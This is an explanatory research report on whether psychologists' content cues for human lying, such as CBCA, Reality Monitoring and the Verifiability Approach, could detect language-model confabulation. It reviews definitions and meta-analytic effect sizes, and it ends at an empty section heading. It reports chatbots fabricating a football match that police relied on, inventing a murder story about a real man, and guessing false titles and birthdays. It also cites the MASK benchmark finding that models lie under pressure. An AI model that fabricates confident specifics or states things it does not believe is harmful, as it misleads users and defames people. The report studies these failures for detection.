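# Can linguistic markers of human fabrication detect model confabulation?

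## Lies, confabulations and errors: what there is to detect

Psychologists who study lying have listed content cues, features that should differ between accounts of real and invented events. Typical cues are sensory detail, mentions of time and place, and checkable facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also invent material, usually in fluent and confident prose. Machine-learning researchers call this hallucination or confabulation. Whether cues devised for people can detect it depends first on what kind of falsehood it is.

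One example appeared in a report that West Midlands Police sent in October 2025 to the group that advises Birmingham City Council on event safety. The police wanted to exclude fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a coming match against Aston Villa. They wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United, in the group stage of the UEFA Europa Conference League, on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Andy Cooke listed the claim first among the report's inaccuracies in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter he wrote as chief inspector of constabulary. One interviewee told his inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had denied to both inspectors and MPs that the force used AI, but later acknowledged the Copilot error in a letter to MPs, as Computing's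 *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported.

The wording might not have given the error away. The sentence names an opponent, a competition, a stage and a date, and on the psychologists' lists such checkable detail counts in favour of an account. West Ham did play on that date. Commsrisk quotes Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, telling MPs that the club beat Olympiacos 1-0. However, Cooke quoted the police's wording, not Copilot's, and an officer may have rewritten Copilot's text.

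*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in the models' own words. Three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three got the title and the year wrong. Comparing the answers shows that at least two must be wrong, but someone who saw only one would have just a plausible title, a university and a date to judge it by.

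### Lies and sincere errors

Whether a statement is a lie depends on its author's state of mind. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that other person to believe it. Philosophers have objected to each condition, and no definition is universally accepted. The traditional definition does not require the statement to be false, so truth and sincerity can vary independently.

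| | The author believes it | The author disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A guide tells visitors that the Colosseum is an ancient amphitheatre. | In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is misleading them, but the comrade is there. |
| **False** | George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it and he is wrong. | Sophie says she got no homework today, and she knows that she did. |

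George made a sincere error, whereas Sartre's prisoner lied even though what he said was true. A speaker can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

Fabrication is a person's deliberate invention of all or part of an account. Most fabrications that interest lie-detection researchers are also lies, but a novelist fabricates without lying because she does not intend readers to take the story as fact.

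Sincerity can be very hard to establish from outside. West Midlands' chief constable told MPs that the belief behind his earlier denial had been "honestly held", Firstpost reported. That would make the denial a sincere error rather than a lie, but its wording would be the same in either case. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported in September that a misconduct investigation into the affair was still open.

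A belief-based definition of deception uses only the table's columns. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) call a text deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whatever the facts are. On their definition, "The Earth revolves around the Sun" is deceptive if the writer believes the opposite and wants to appear informed. To label texts this way, they asked people to argue for a given statement and to report their own belief about it. In later rounds they asked about belief both before and after the writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind. Classifiers did about as well as chance on the resulting texts.

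### Confabulation and hallucination

In medicine, confabulation is a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory with no intention to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) compares this definition with the machine one, in which a model fills gaps in its information with plausible-sounding words. The paper adds that healthy people often fictionalise details of their stories without meaning to. Both the clinical and machine senses involve filling a gap with something plausible, without intending to deceive. In this report, confabulation means fluent false or unsupported content produced to fill a gap, with no intent to deceive.

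Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, it covers answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or inconsistent when the question is repeated. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. If the model had answered 3 July every time, it would still have been wrong, but its answers would not have shown the inconsistency described in the narrower definition.

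Hallucination is a wider and looser term. In people, it means perceiving something that isn't there. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining “Hallucination” in LLMs*, therefore consider it a poor name for a fault in a system that has no experiences. Machine-learning researchers use it for output that is false or unsupported by its source. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, found no settled definition in the field. Their own definition covers any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Under the last criterion, a correct answer without an adequate source is also a hallucination.

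"False" and "unsupported" therefore need separate labels. A statement is false if the world is otherwise. It is unsupported if the source that the author was meant to rely on, such as a document or a user's question, does not back it up. Berberette and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation with a girl and a river contradicts the source, and the usual name for that is an intrinsic hallucination. A translation with a "large" creek adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out, which makes it extrinsic. The creek may well have been large. (The labels shift between papers: Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.)

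A source can also fully support a false statement. If the police copied Copilot's result faithfully, their false sentence about West Ham matched it, and a detector that compares a text with its source would not have flagged the sentence.

Many texts are only partly false. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. According to the privacy group noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A single score for the whole text would not show which part was invented.

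### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities, and later rounds of training adjust them. A model with a search tool has extra text to work from, but it composes its answer in the same way. The model produces false answers by the same process as true ones.

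Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why some answers go wrong even if every training text is correct. A model can learn grammar, spelling and politeness from examples because they follow patterns, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact it has not seen, such as an obscure person's birthday. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after the first stage of training is, roughly, at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text.

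OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because later training could teach the model to abstain. But most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who selects models by benchmark score favours models that guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The three answers, all wrong, were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

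This is discouraging for content cues, since models learn the form of a good answer well and may reproduce it even when the fact is missing. But a shared process can still leave different traces, for instance if a model's phrasing becomes generic where it lacks information. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activity carried signals about whether its answers were accurate. Researchers have to measure whether such a signal affects the wording.

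### Three questions that studies merge

Someone who runs a detector over a text may want to know any of three things:

1. Did a machine write it?
2. Is it false, or unsupported by its source?
3. Does its author believe otherwise?

Research on human deception cues mostly addresses the third question, while someone checking a chatbot's answer usually needs an answer to the second. A method's success on one question is weak evidence that it will succeed on the others. For example, a perfect detector of machine-written prose would flag every chatbot answer, including the correct ones.

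Cooke's list of police inaccuracies shows that the first two questions have little to do with each other. Besides the West Ham match, the list includes a claim that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told his inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. The claim looks like an ordinary human mix-up, and it is as specific as the sentence from Copilot.

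Responses that a dataset labels as hallucinations may have been written by people. Sui and colleagues compared "hallucinated" with truthful responses in three collections of dialogue, and found the hallucinated ones more story-like. But in FaithDial, one of the three, people wrote the original responses and annotators labelled those that departed from the source material as hallucinations, so a difference found there concerns unsupported human writing. Another collection, BEGIN, mixes human responses with those of older models such as GPT-2.

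Tests of honesty have often conflated the second and third questions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that many supposed honesty tests only measure how much a model knows. To separate the two, they first put the model under pressure, for instance by having it write a press statement that a falsehood would help. Then they asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times, and treated a consistent answer as its "belief". They counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scenarios build in an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues did not check for separately, so "lie" here means a statement made under pressure that contradicts the model's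 "belief".

They recorded "no belief" when a model's neutral answers were inconsistent or showed no knowledge. DeepSeek's three birthdays fit that description, because the model had no stable answer that any of the dates could contradict. Confabulation of this kind belongs in neither column of the table above, and a cue that works because liars know the truth and hide it has no basis for detecting it.

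### How large a difference has to be

If a cue differs between true and false texts, its usefulness depends on how much the two groups overlap. The standard measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by their common standard deviation. If true accounts average 20 checkable details and invented ones 17.8, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group, then *d* = 2.2/4 = 0.55.

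A second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true text outscores a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, AUC follows directly from *d*. Take one text from each group and subtract the false text's score from the true one's. Counted in standard deviations, this difference averages *d*, and because the variances of the two scores add up, its own standard deviation is √2. The true text wins whenever the difference is above zero, and so

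AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. For *d* = 0.55 this is Φ(0.389), or about 0.65.

In practice a reader has one text and must decide. The natural cut-off is midway between the two averages, at 18.9 details in the example. Each average then lies *d*/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, and the share of texts on the correct side is

accuracy = Φ(*d*/2).

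For *d* = 0.55, classification accuracy is Φ(0.275), or about 61%. That means misclassifying 39 of every 100 true accounts and 39 of every 100 invented ones, compared with 50 of each by random guessing.

| *d* | AUC | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |

A cue would need a *d* of about 2.6 to be right nine times in ten. How useful a flag is in practice also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are false.

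The conversions are accurate only if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Counts of details in short answers tend to cluster near zero, and in that case it is better to compute AUC directly from the scores. Statistical significance cannot replace either measure. With 10,000 texts in each group, a *d* of 0.05 would be highly significant, but a reader who relied on that difference would be right only about 51% of the time.

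## How to score an account for signs of real experience

To compute Cohen's *d* for a cue, researchers need a score for every account. In much of the work on human lying, trained raters score transcripts against a list of criteria. The lists differ in which features they count and in the theory of why a liar's account should contain fewer of them.

### Criteria-Based Content Analysis

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) began as a way to assess children's statements in sexual abuse cases, where a court often has only a child's word against a defendant's and adults tend to mistrust what children say. In 1954 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that courts could call psychologists or psychiatrists to assess such statements, and several of these experts drew up criteria from their casework. One of them, Udo Undeutsch, proposed the assumption behind the method, that accounts of real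 experience differ in content and quality from invented ones. Psychologists call this the Undeutsch hypothesis. Max Steller and Günter Köhnken combined the experts' lists into 19 criteria and published them in English in the late 1980s.

Each criterion counts in favour of the account. Its absence is not evidence of a lie, since a small child or an inarticulate adult may leave it out too. The groups below are the original ones, as listed by Maier, Niehaus and colleagues (2018), in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*. The descriptions follow Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018), in *A true denial or a false confession?*

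| Group | Criterion | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | 1. Logical structure | The account does not contradict itself |
| | 2. Unstructured production | Events come out of chronological order |
| | 3. Quantity of details | Full description of the event, place and people |
| Specific contents | 4. Contextual embedding | Links to particular places, times and relationships |
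| | 5. Descriptions of interactions | Actions that lead to reactions |
| | 6. Reproduction of conversation | Speech in the speakers' own manner |
| | 7. Unexpected complications | An obstacle interrupts events |
| Peculiarities of content | 8. Unusual details | Something odd or surprising |
| | 9. Superfluous details | Details that the story does not need |
| | 10. Details reported accurately but misunderstood | The witness describes something without grasping its meaning |
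| | 11. Related external associations | Links to earlier, related events |
| | 12. Subjective mental state | The witness's own feelings and thoughts |
| | 13. Perpetrator's mental state | Feelings or motives that the witness attributes to the accused |
| Motivation-related content | 14. Spontaneous corrections | The witness corrects the account without prompting |
| | 15. Admitting lack of memory | "I don't remember" |
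| | 16. Doubts about one's own testimony | The witness remarks that part of it sounds unlikely |
| | 17. Self-deprecation | Details that reflect badly on the witness |
| | 18. Pardoning the perpetrator | Excuses for the accused |
| Offence-specific elements | 19. Details characteristic of the offence | Features typical of the crime that most people would not expect |

Köhnken gave two reasons why liars should score lower. The first 13 criteria are cognitive, meaning a liar would find them hard to make up. Someone who never lived through an event has to build it from a script, a general idea of how such events go, and scripts do not include odd interruptions or pointless details. Criteria 14 to 18 are motivational, meaning any liar could meet them, but most would rather not because they think statements like "I don't remember" sound suspicious.

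The two reasons overlap, because a liar may also have views about the cognitive criteria. In 2014 Renate Volbert and Steller therefore regrouped the list into ordinary memory details, which liars should want to include, and details that depart from the script, which liars should avoid. To test this, Maier and colleagues asked 135 people to imagine a man who will lose his job unless he can explain convincingly why he is late again, and to rate how much each criterion would help or harm his lie. Participants expected most of the memory details, which include places, times and feelings, to help. They expected the other criteria to do harm, except for self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator. If liars act on such views, place and time details can expose them only if they invent those details badly. However, the participants only gave opinions about lying and did not have to produce the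 lie.

Raters score a criterion on a three-point scale (never, occasionally or often present), on a seven-point scale, or by counting how often it occurs. In *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) know of no study that examined whether the choice of method matters. Researchers then add up the 19 scores with equal weight, but court experts usually don't. Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024) explain in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* that there is no cut-off above which a statement counts as true. The expert instead compares the statement with what they would expect from this person about this kind of event. This allows for a shy or very young witness, but raters agree less often when they weight the criteria differently.

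In court work, CBCA is one stage of a longer procedure called Statement Validity Assessment. Vrij and colleagues divide it into four stages:

1. The expert studies the case file.
2. An interviewer takes a statement in a semi-structured interview.
3. The expert scores the transcript with CBCA.
4. The expert goes through the Validity Checklist, which asks what else could explain the result.

The checklist is necessary because CBCA scores depend on more than whether the account is true. Older children score higher than younger ones, and a good interview draws out more than a poor one. Wojciechowski and colleagues list 11 items. Some concern the witness, such as language or knowledge beyond the witness's years, inappropriate emotion and openness to suggestion. Others cover leading questions and other faults in the interview, possible motives for a false report, pressure from other people, and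 how the witness first came to tell the story. The last three cover conflicts between the statement and the laws of nature, other statements or physical evidence.

This final stage is also the most subjective. Swedish experts sometimes disagreed about how the checklist factors had affected children's statements. Köhnken told Vrij in 1997 that when two experts disagreed in a German criminal case, the checklist was the most likely reason. Most experiments report only a CBCA total, which is just part of what a court expert would use.

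### Reality Monitoring

Reality Monitoring (RM) started as a theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones, such as whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that the two kinds of memory differ in content. People perceive a real event through their senses, at some place and time, so the memory should contain sensory, spatial and temporal detail. An imagined event comes from their own thinking, so the memory should contain more "cognitive operations", or traces of thought and reasoning. Vrij and colleagues give the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night", in which the speaker infers that they wore a coat instead of remembering it.

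Researchers who study lying added the assumption that people describe events they perceived when they tell the truth and events they imagined when they lie. Under that assumption, a rater can look for the same contents in another person's words.

Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, trace how the theory became a scoring sheet. Johnson's group wrote a questionnaire of 39 items on which people rated their own memories, and other researchers later adapted it for judging testimony. One widely used version has eight criteria:

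- **Clarity:** how clear and vivid the account is.
- **Sensory information:** what the speaker saw, heard, smelled, tasted or felt.
- **Spatial information:** where things happened, and where people and objects were in relation to each other.
- **Temporal information:** when things happened, in what order and for how long.
- **Affect:** the speaker's feelings.
- **Reconstructability:** whether a reader could piece the event together from the account.
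- **Realism:** whether the story is plausible.
- **Cognitive operations:** reasoning and inference. The scoring is reversed, so more of it counts against the account.

Another version includes only visual, auditory, spatial and temporal details. Because there is no standard list, two studies that both report an RM score may have added up different criteria.

Raters can learn RM coding in a few hours, whereas Vrij and colleagues cite a recommendation of three weeks' training for the full Statement Validity Assessment. Raters still need to apply the RM rules carefully. For *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse*, Niveau (2020) coded 96 statements and counted only direct perceptions during the event. "There was music" and "the light was bright" counted, but "the house was big" and "he came into the room" did not. "He spoke loudly" counted as a sound detail, but "he told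 me with malice" did not, presumably because malice is an interpretation. "It was disgusting" counted as a taste, though another rater might call it a feeling. Niveau was the only rater, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed.

Cognitive operations are the hardest criterion to interpret. Gancedo and colleagues found more reasoning in imagined accounts when raters counted instances, as the theory predicts, but more in accounts of perceived events when raters used rating scales.

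RM theory also doesn't fully fit liars. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, point out that RM describes people who are sincerely unsure or mistaken about a memory, while liars shape their accounts to convince. A liar who knows that detail is persuasive can add a smell or a sound on purpose. Many liars also tell a largely true story with one false part. Vrij and colleagues report that these accounts also contain fewer sensory and contextual details, which is hard to explain by saying the speaker only imagined the event.

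### The Verifiability Approach

Nahari, Vrij and Ronald Fisher built the Verifiability Approach on a liar's tactics. A liar wants to give plenty of detail because detailed accounts seem honest, but an investigator might check those details. One way out is to supply details that nobody can check. Raters therefore ask of each detail whether an investigator could confirm it. On the list that Vrij and colleagues give, a detail is checkable if it concerns an activity that

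- the speaker carried out with a named person,
- a named person witnessed,
- a security camera or a photograph recorded, or
- left a digital trace, such as a phone call, or a physical one, such as a receipt.

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. The kitchen alibi may be just as true, but the police can check little of it.

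Whether a detail can be checked often depends on the details around it. If a witness says she heard a dog bark, nobody can check it until she says where and when. Nahari and Nisin therefore expect liars to offer sights and sounds without tying them to a time and place.

The cue is the number of checkable details in the account. Some researchers also treat a large number of uncheckable details as a sign of lying. But honest people also describe things no one can check, such as time spent alone at home, and *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* says that this indicator does not belong to the method.

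Interviewers can increase the difference by telling people that someone may check what they say. In *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people in Italy to write to their doctor for a sick note. Half said they had had COVID-19, and the others had to pretend. Honest writers gave an average of 11.0 checkable details with the warning and 4.7 without it, while pretenders gave about 2.3 and 2.4. The researchers counted details that someone could have checked, but did not verify them. They also relied on people's own reports of infection to identify the honest group.

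### Why liars say less

RM and the cognitive criteria of CBCA both imply that liars cannot supply the missing detail, but researchers now also think that liars often choose to leave it out. A short story gives investigators fewer leads, is easier to repeat consistently, and leaves the liar free to watch the interviewer's reactions and control their own behaviour.

Vrij and colleagues describe two experiments that separate being unable to give details from being unwilling to give them. In the first, everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what people had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, yet they reported fewer details than the truth tellers. In the second experiment, the liars left out one aspect of the mission and reported the rest truthfully. They again gave less detail on the parts that both groups told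 truthfully. They were also more likely to say that they had kept the story simple, and people who did so gave fewer details.

Nobody in these comparisons had to invent anything, so unwillingness alone can make an account less detailed. Inability may still be the cause in other cases, and a detail count can't distinguish between the two.

### Scientific Content Analysis

Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) also uses a list of cues, but its developer, the former Israeli polygraph examiner Avinoam Sapir, gave no theory of why they should work. The examinee writes down everything that happened in a given period, without an interviewer. An analyst then marks the text with colours, circles and underlining. *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that 20% of a statement should lead up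 to the main event, 50% should describe it and 30% should cover the aftermath. Analysts treat a statement as more suspect the further it departs from these proportions. They also treat a change of wording, for example from "the car" to "the vehicle", as a sign of deception unless events in the story justify it. The manual does not explain what counts as a justification.

SCAN and CBCA sometimes score the same words in opposite ways. If a witness writes "it was about nine, no, nearer ten", CBCA counts the spontaneous correction as a sign of real experience, while SCAN counts it as a sign of deceit. The same happens with admitted gaps in memory. Police and other agencies around the world use SCAN, although laboratory studies have found no evidence that it detects lies. It also has no official list of criteria and no total score, so Bogaard and colleagues had to apply their own numerical scale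 to test it.

### Scoring a lost suitcase

Raters need a rule for what counts as one detail before they start counting. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, "the thief sat at the rightmost table" contained four details: the thief, the sitting, "rightmost" and the table. In *It Takes Two*, coders counted five details in a sentence about a young guy in a white, checkered shirt who was shouting. They treated "checkered shirt" as one detail, and would have counted six if they had separated the adjective from the noun, as in the first study. Both sets of researchers were coding accounts of filmed events, for which total detail was the natural measure. An RM rater counts only certain kinds of detail and leaves out plain actions and objects.

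The account in this table is invented for illustration. The rater counts each piece of information once, in the column where it fits best. The last column shows the number of activities an investigator could confirm.

| Line | Sensory | Spatial | Temporal | Affect | Cognitive operations | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I flew from Lisbon to Manchester on 4 March. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
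| 2. I stood by carousel 3 for forty minutes. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The belt squealed, and the air smelled of floor polish. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. My dark green suitcase never came out. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. I felt sick. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Someone must have taken it by mistake, because green cases are common. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. At the airline's desk, a woman called Denise gave me a claim form. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
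| 8. Then my neighbour drove me home. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

Line 1 has two places and a date, and the airline's passenger records could confirm the flight. Line 2 gives a position and a duration. The squeal and the smell in line 3 are sensory details, as is the colour in line 4. Line 5 reports a feeling. In line 6 the traveller reasons about what must have happened, which counts as a cognitive operation. Line 7 has a location and a named witness. Line 8 gives a place and the order of events ("then"), and an investigator could trace the neighbour. Adding the first four columns and subtracting the fifth gives an RM score of 11.

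A second rater might reasonably score three of these lines differently. The traveller would know the colour of her own suitcase whether or not she had lost it, so "dark green" may not count as something she perceived during the event. "I felt sick" could describe a physical sensation, which would move it from affect to sensory. And "then" may seem too slight to count as temporal information. With these changes the score falls to 9. Both raters find three sensory details but agree on only two of them, so column totals can match even when raters disagree about individual lines.

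The checkable count is even less stable. The account doesn't name the neighbour, so a strict reading of the list above would exclude the drive home and leave two checkable activities. Nahari and Nisin would keep the drive because the police could ask who the neighbour was, but they would call it a low-resolution detail, and they expect liars to prefer those to names. A more generous rater could also assume that a camera covered carousel 3 and count Denise and the claim form separately, which would bring the total to five.

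Gancedo and colleagues found that the correlation between raters averaged 0.82 for individual criteria across the RM studies that reported it. A correlation shows whether two raters put accounts in a similar order. It would be 1 even if one rater always counted two fewer details than the other, so a cut-off that works with one rater's counts may fail with another's despite high published reliability.

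Length affects the score too. Suppose the traveller adds: "On Wednesday I rang the airline from my kitchen. The line crackled, and nobody could tell me anything." The new sentences contain a day, a place and a sound, so the first rater's score rises from 11 to 14. The phone call adds a checkable activity. But the account has also grown from 68 words to 86, so the score stays at about 16 per 100 words.

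The sick-note study shows the same effect in real data. When writers were not warned about checks, honest writers gave about twice as many checkable details as pretenders, but they also gave about twice as many details overall (19.0 against 9.1). Checkable details made up 27% of the total for honest writers and 28% for pretenders, so honest writers gave more checkable details because they gave more details of every kind.

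Scoring per 100 words is not always appropriate, because the methods predict that truthful people will say more, and dividing by length removes that part of the difference. The raw count may be informative if speakers chose how much to say, but it partly reflects outside influences if a form, a word limit or a talkative interviewer determined the length. Reporting the count, the number of words and the rate together lets a reader see which of them differs.

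Even a reliable score is hard to interpret on its own. Brennen and Magnussen compare the task to judging whether a single piece of string is long. To say whether a score of 11 is high for an account of a lost suitcase, a rater would need scores from true and invented accounts that other people gave in answer to the same question.

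## How well hand-scored criteria separate true from invented human accounts

Psychologists have collected comparison scores of this kind in dozens of experiments, mostly by asking some people to describe an event truthfully and others to lie about it. In meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise studies, total CBCA or RM scores for true and invented accounts usually differ by about half a standard deviation. A reader who relied on such a score would judge about 61% of accounts correctly.

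Most cues to lying do much worse. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, many of them about voice, face and posture. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the median effect across 88 cues as *d* = 0.10. At that size the scores of liars and truth tellers overlap by 96%, and a reader relying on such a cue would be right 52% of the time. DePaulo's team had little data on some content criteria. Gancedo and colleagues point out that the estimate for realism came from one study and the one for sensory information from four.

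Later meta-analyses combined more studies. The CBCA and Verifiability Approach figures below come from the review by Vrij and colleagues, and the RM figure comes from Gancedo and colleagues. The last column gives Φ(*d*/2) for each effect.

| What raters scored | Studies | Effect | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA total, adults | 39 | 0.55 | 61% |
| CBCA total, children | 22 | 0.78 | 65% |
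| RM total | 40 | 0.54 | 61% |
| Checkable details (Verifiability Approach) | 14 | 0.42 | 58% |

Totals work better than single criteria. In adults, the cognitive criteria of CBCA have an average *d* of 0.29 and the motivational ones only 0.13. A total can exceed its parts because the quirks of individual criteria partly cancel out. If *n* criteria each have the same *d*, and any two of them correlate at *r* within each group, then

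*d* of the total = *d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

If 13 criteria each have *d* = 0.29 and the correlation between them is assumed to be *r* = 0.2, the total score has an effect size of 0.57. Each further criterion of the same quality adds less, and the total's effect size cannot exceed *d*/√*r*, which is 0.65 here.

The RM criteria differ widely in effect size. Gancedo and colleagues found the largest effect for temporal information (0.51), followed by reconstructability (0.44), realism (0.42), clarity and sensory information (both 0.36) and spatial information (0.25). Affect made no difference (0.02). They expected the direction of the effect to hold across studies only for temporal information. For the other criteria, a new study might find higher scores in the imagined accounts than in the true ones.

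SCAN has failed in laboratory tests and has no comparable result in its favour. Its supporters often cite a study of real suspects' statements that reported about 85% accuracy, but Vrij and colleagues object that, for most of the suspects, nobody knew whether they had lied.

The interview method also affects how much true and invented accounts differ. Vrij and colleagues describe verbal differences in unprompted accounts as faint and unreliable. When interviewers ask for details that someone could check, the effect for checkable details rises from 0.42 to 0.80. The difference is larger still with Strategic Use of Evidence, in which interviewers hold back evidence such as camera footage and compare the suspect's answers with it. Across eight studies, consistency with the evidence separated truth tellers from liars by *d* = 1.06. This suggests that checking an account against outside facts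 is more useful than judging its content alone. However, Vrij and colleagues note that these experiments were built around evidence the interviewer already had, which may have favoured the method.

### Why one meta-analysis found twice the effect

In *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016) combined 56 studies of CBCA and RM and found a much higher figure, *g* = 1.03, where *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. Individual studies ranged from −0.25 to 3.67. I², the percentage of variation in results due to real differences between studies rather than sampling error, was above 92%. With so much variation, the average is of little use for predicting what the next study will find.

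Much of the excess comes from how researchers used the criteria to tell true statements from invented ones. In 27 studies they compared average total scores, and the effect was 0.51, in line with the table above. In another 23 they used a discriminant function, a formula that weights the criteria to separate the true and invented statements in the sample as well as possible, and the effect was 1.70. In the other six, a person made the decision, and the effect was 1.09.

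Studies that classify statements report hits and errors instead of average scores, so Oberlader and colleagues converted their results with

*d* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true accounts that the method calls true, *F* is the share of invented accounts that it calls true, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. If a method is right about 80% of both kinds, then *H* = 0.8, *F* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. At 60%, *d* is 0.51. The gap between the two groups of studies is therefore roughly the gap between 80% and 60% accuracy.

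The 80% figure is probably too high. The weights in a discriminant function fit chance features of the sample as well as real differences, which is called overfitting. Suppose a researcher scores 30 true and 30 invented statements on 19 criteria that are pure noise. The best-fitting function will classify about three quarters of those 60 statements correctly, but it will do no better than guessing on new ones. With eight noise criteria, the length of one common reality monitoring (RM) list, accuracy on the original statements is about 65%.

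Researchers can correct for overfitting by testing the function on statements they did not use to set the weights. Only three of the 23 studies did so. They averaged 1.19, compared with 1.78 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and three studies are too few to show how much of the effect comes from overfitting. Some of it may be real, since sensible weights can improve on a simple sum.

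Overfitting may also explain why estimates of RM's effect differ. Oberlader and colleagues put it at 1.26, more than twice the 0.54 that Gancedo and colleagues later found. But Oberlader's estimate came from only ten studies, because the team used the CBCA result whenever a study tested both methods. Eight of the ten used discriminant functions, which can overfit.

In 2012 Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied televised appeals for the return of a missing relative, some of them made by people who had murdered that relative. Four cues together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language) identified the liars with 90% accuracy. In 2025 ten Brinke applied the cues to new appeals. UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that some of the cues appeared again, but overall they did no better than chance. Two of the four cues are facial, so this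 was not a test of CBCA or RM, but it shows why a success rate needs checking on cases that weren't used to choose the cues.

Studies of real crimes can exaggerate accuracy for another reason. Field researchers often rely on a confession to decide that an accusation was true. If a child gives a true but sparse statement, the evidence is weak and the guilty person has less reason to confess, so the researchers may never count the statement as true. True accounts with low scores then drop out of the comparison. Oberlader and colleagues found an effect of 1.66 in six field studies and 0.95 in laboratory studies, though this difference was not significant either.

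### Small studies and unpublished results

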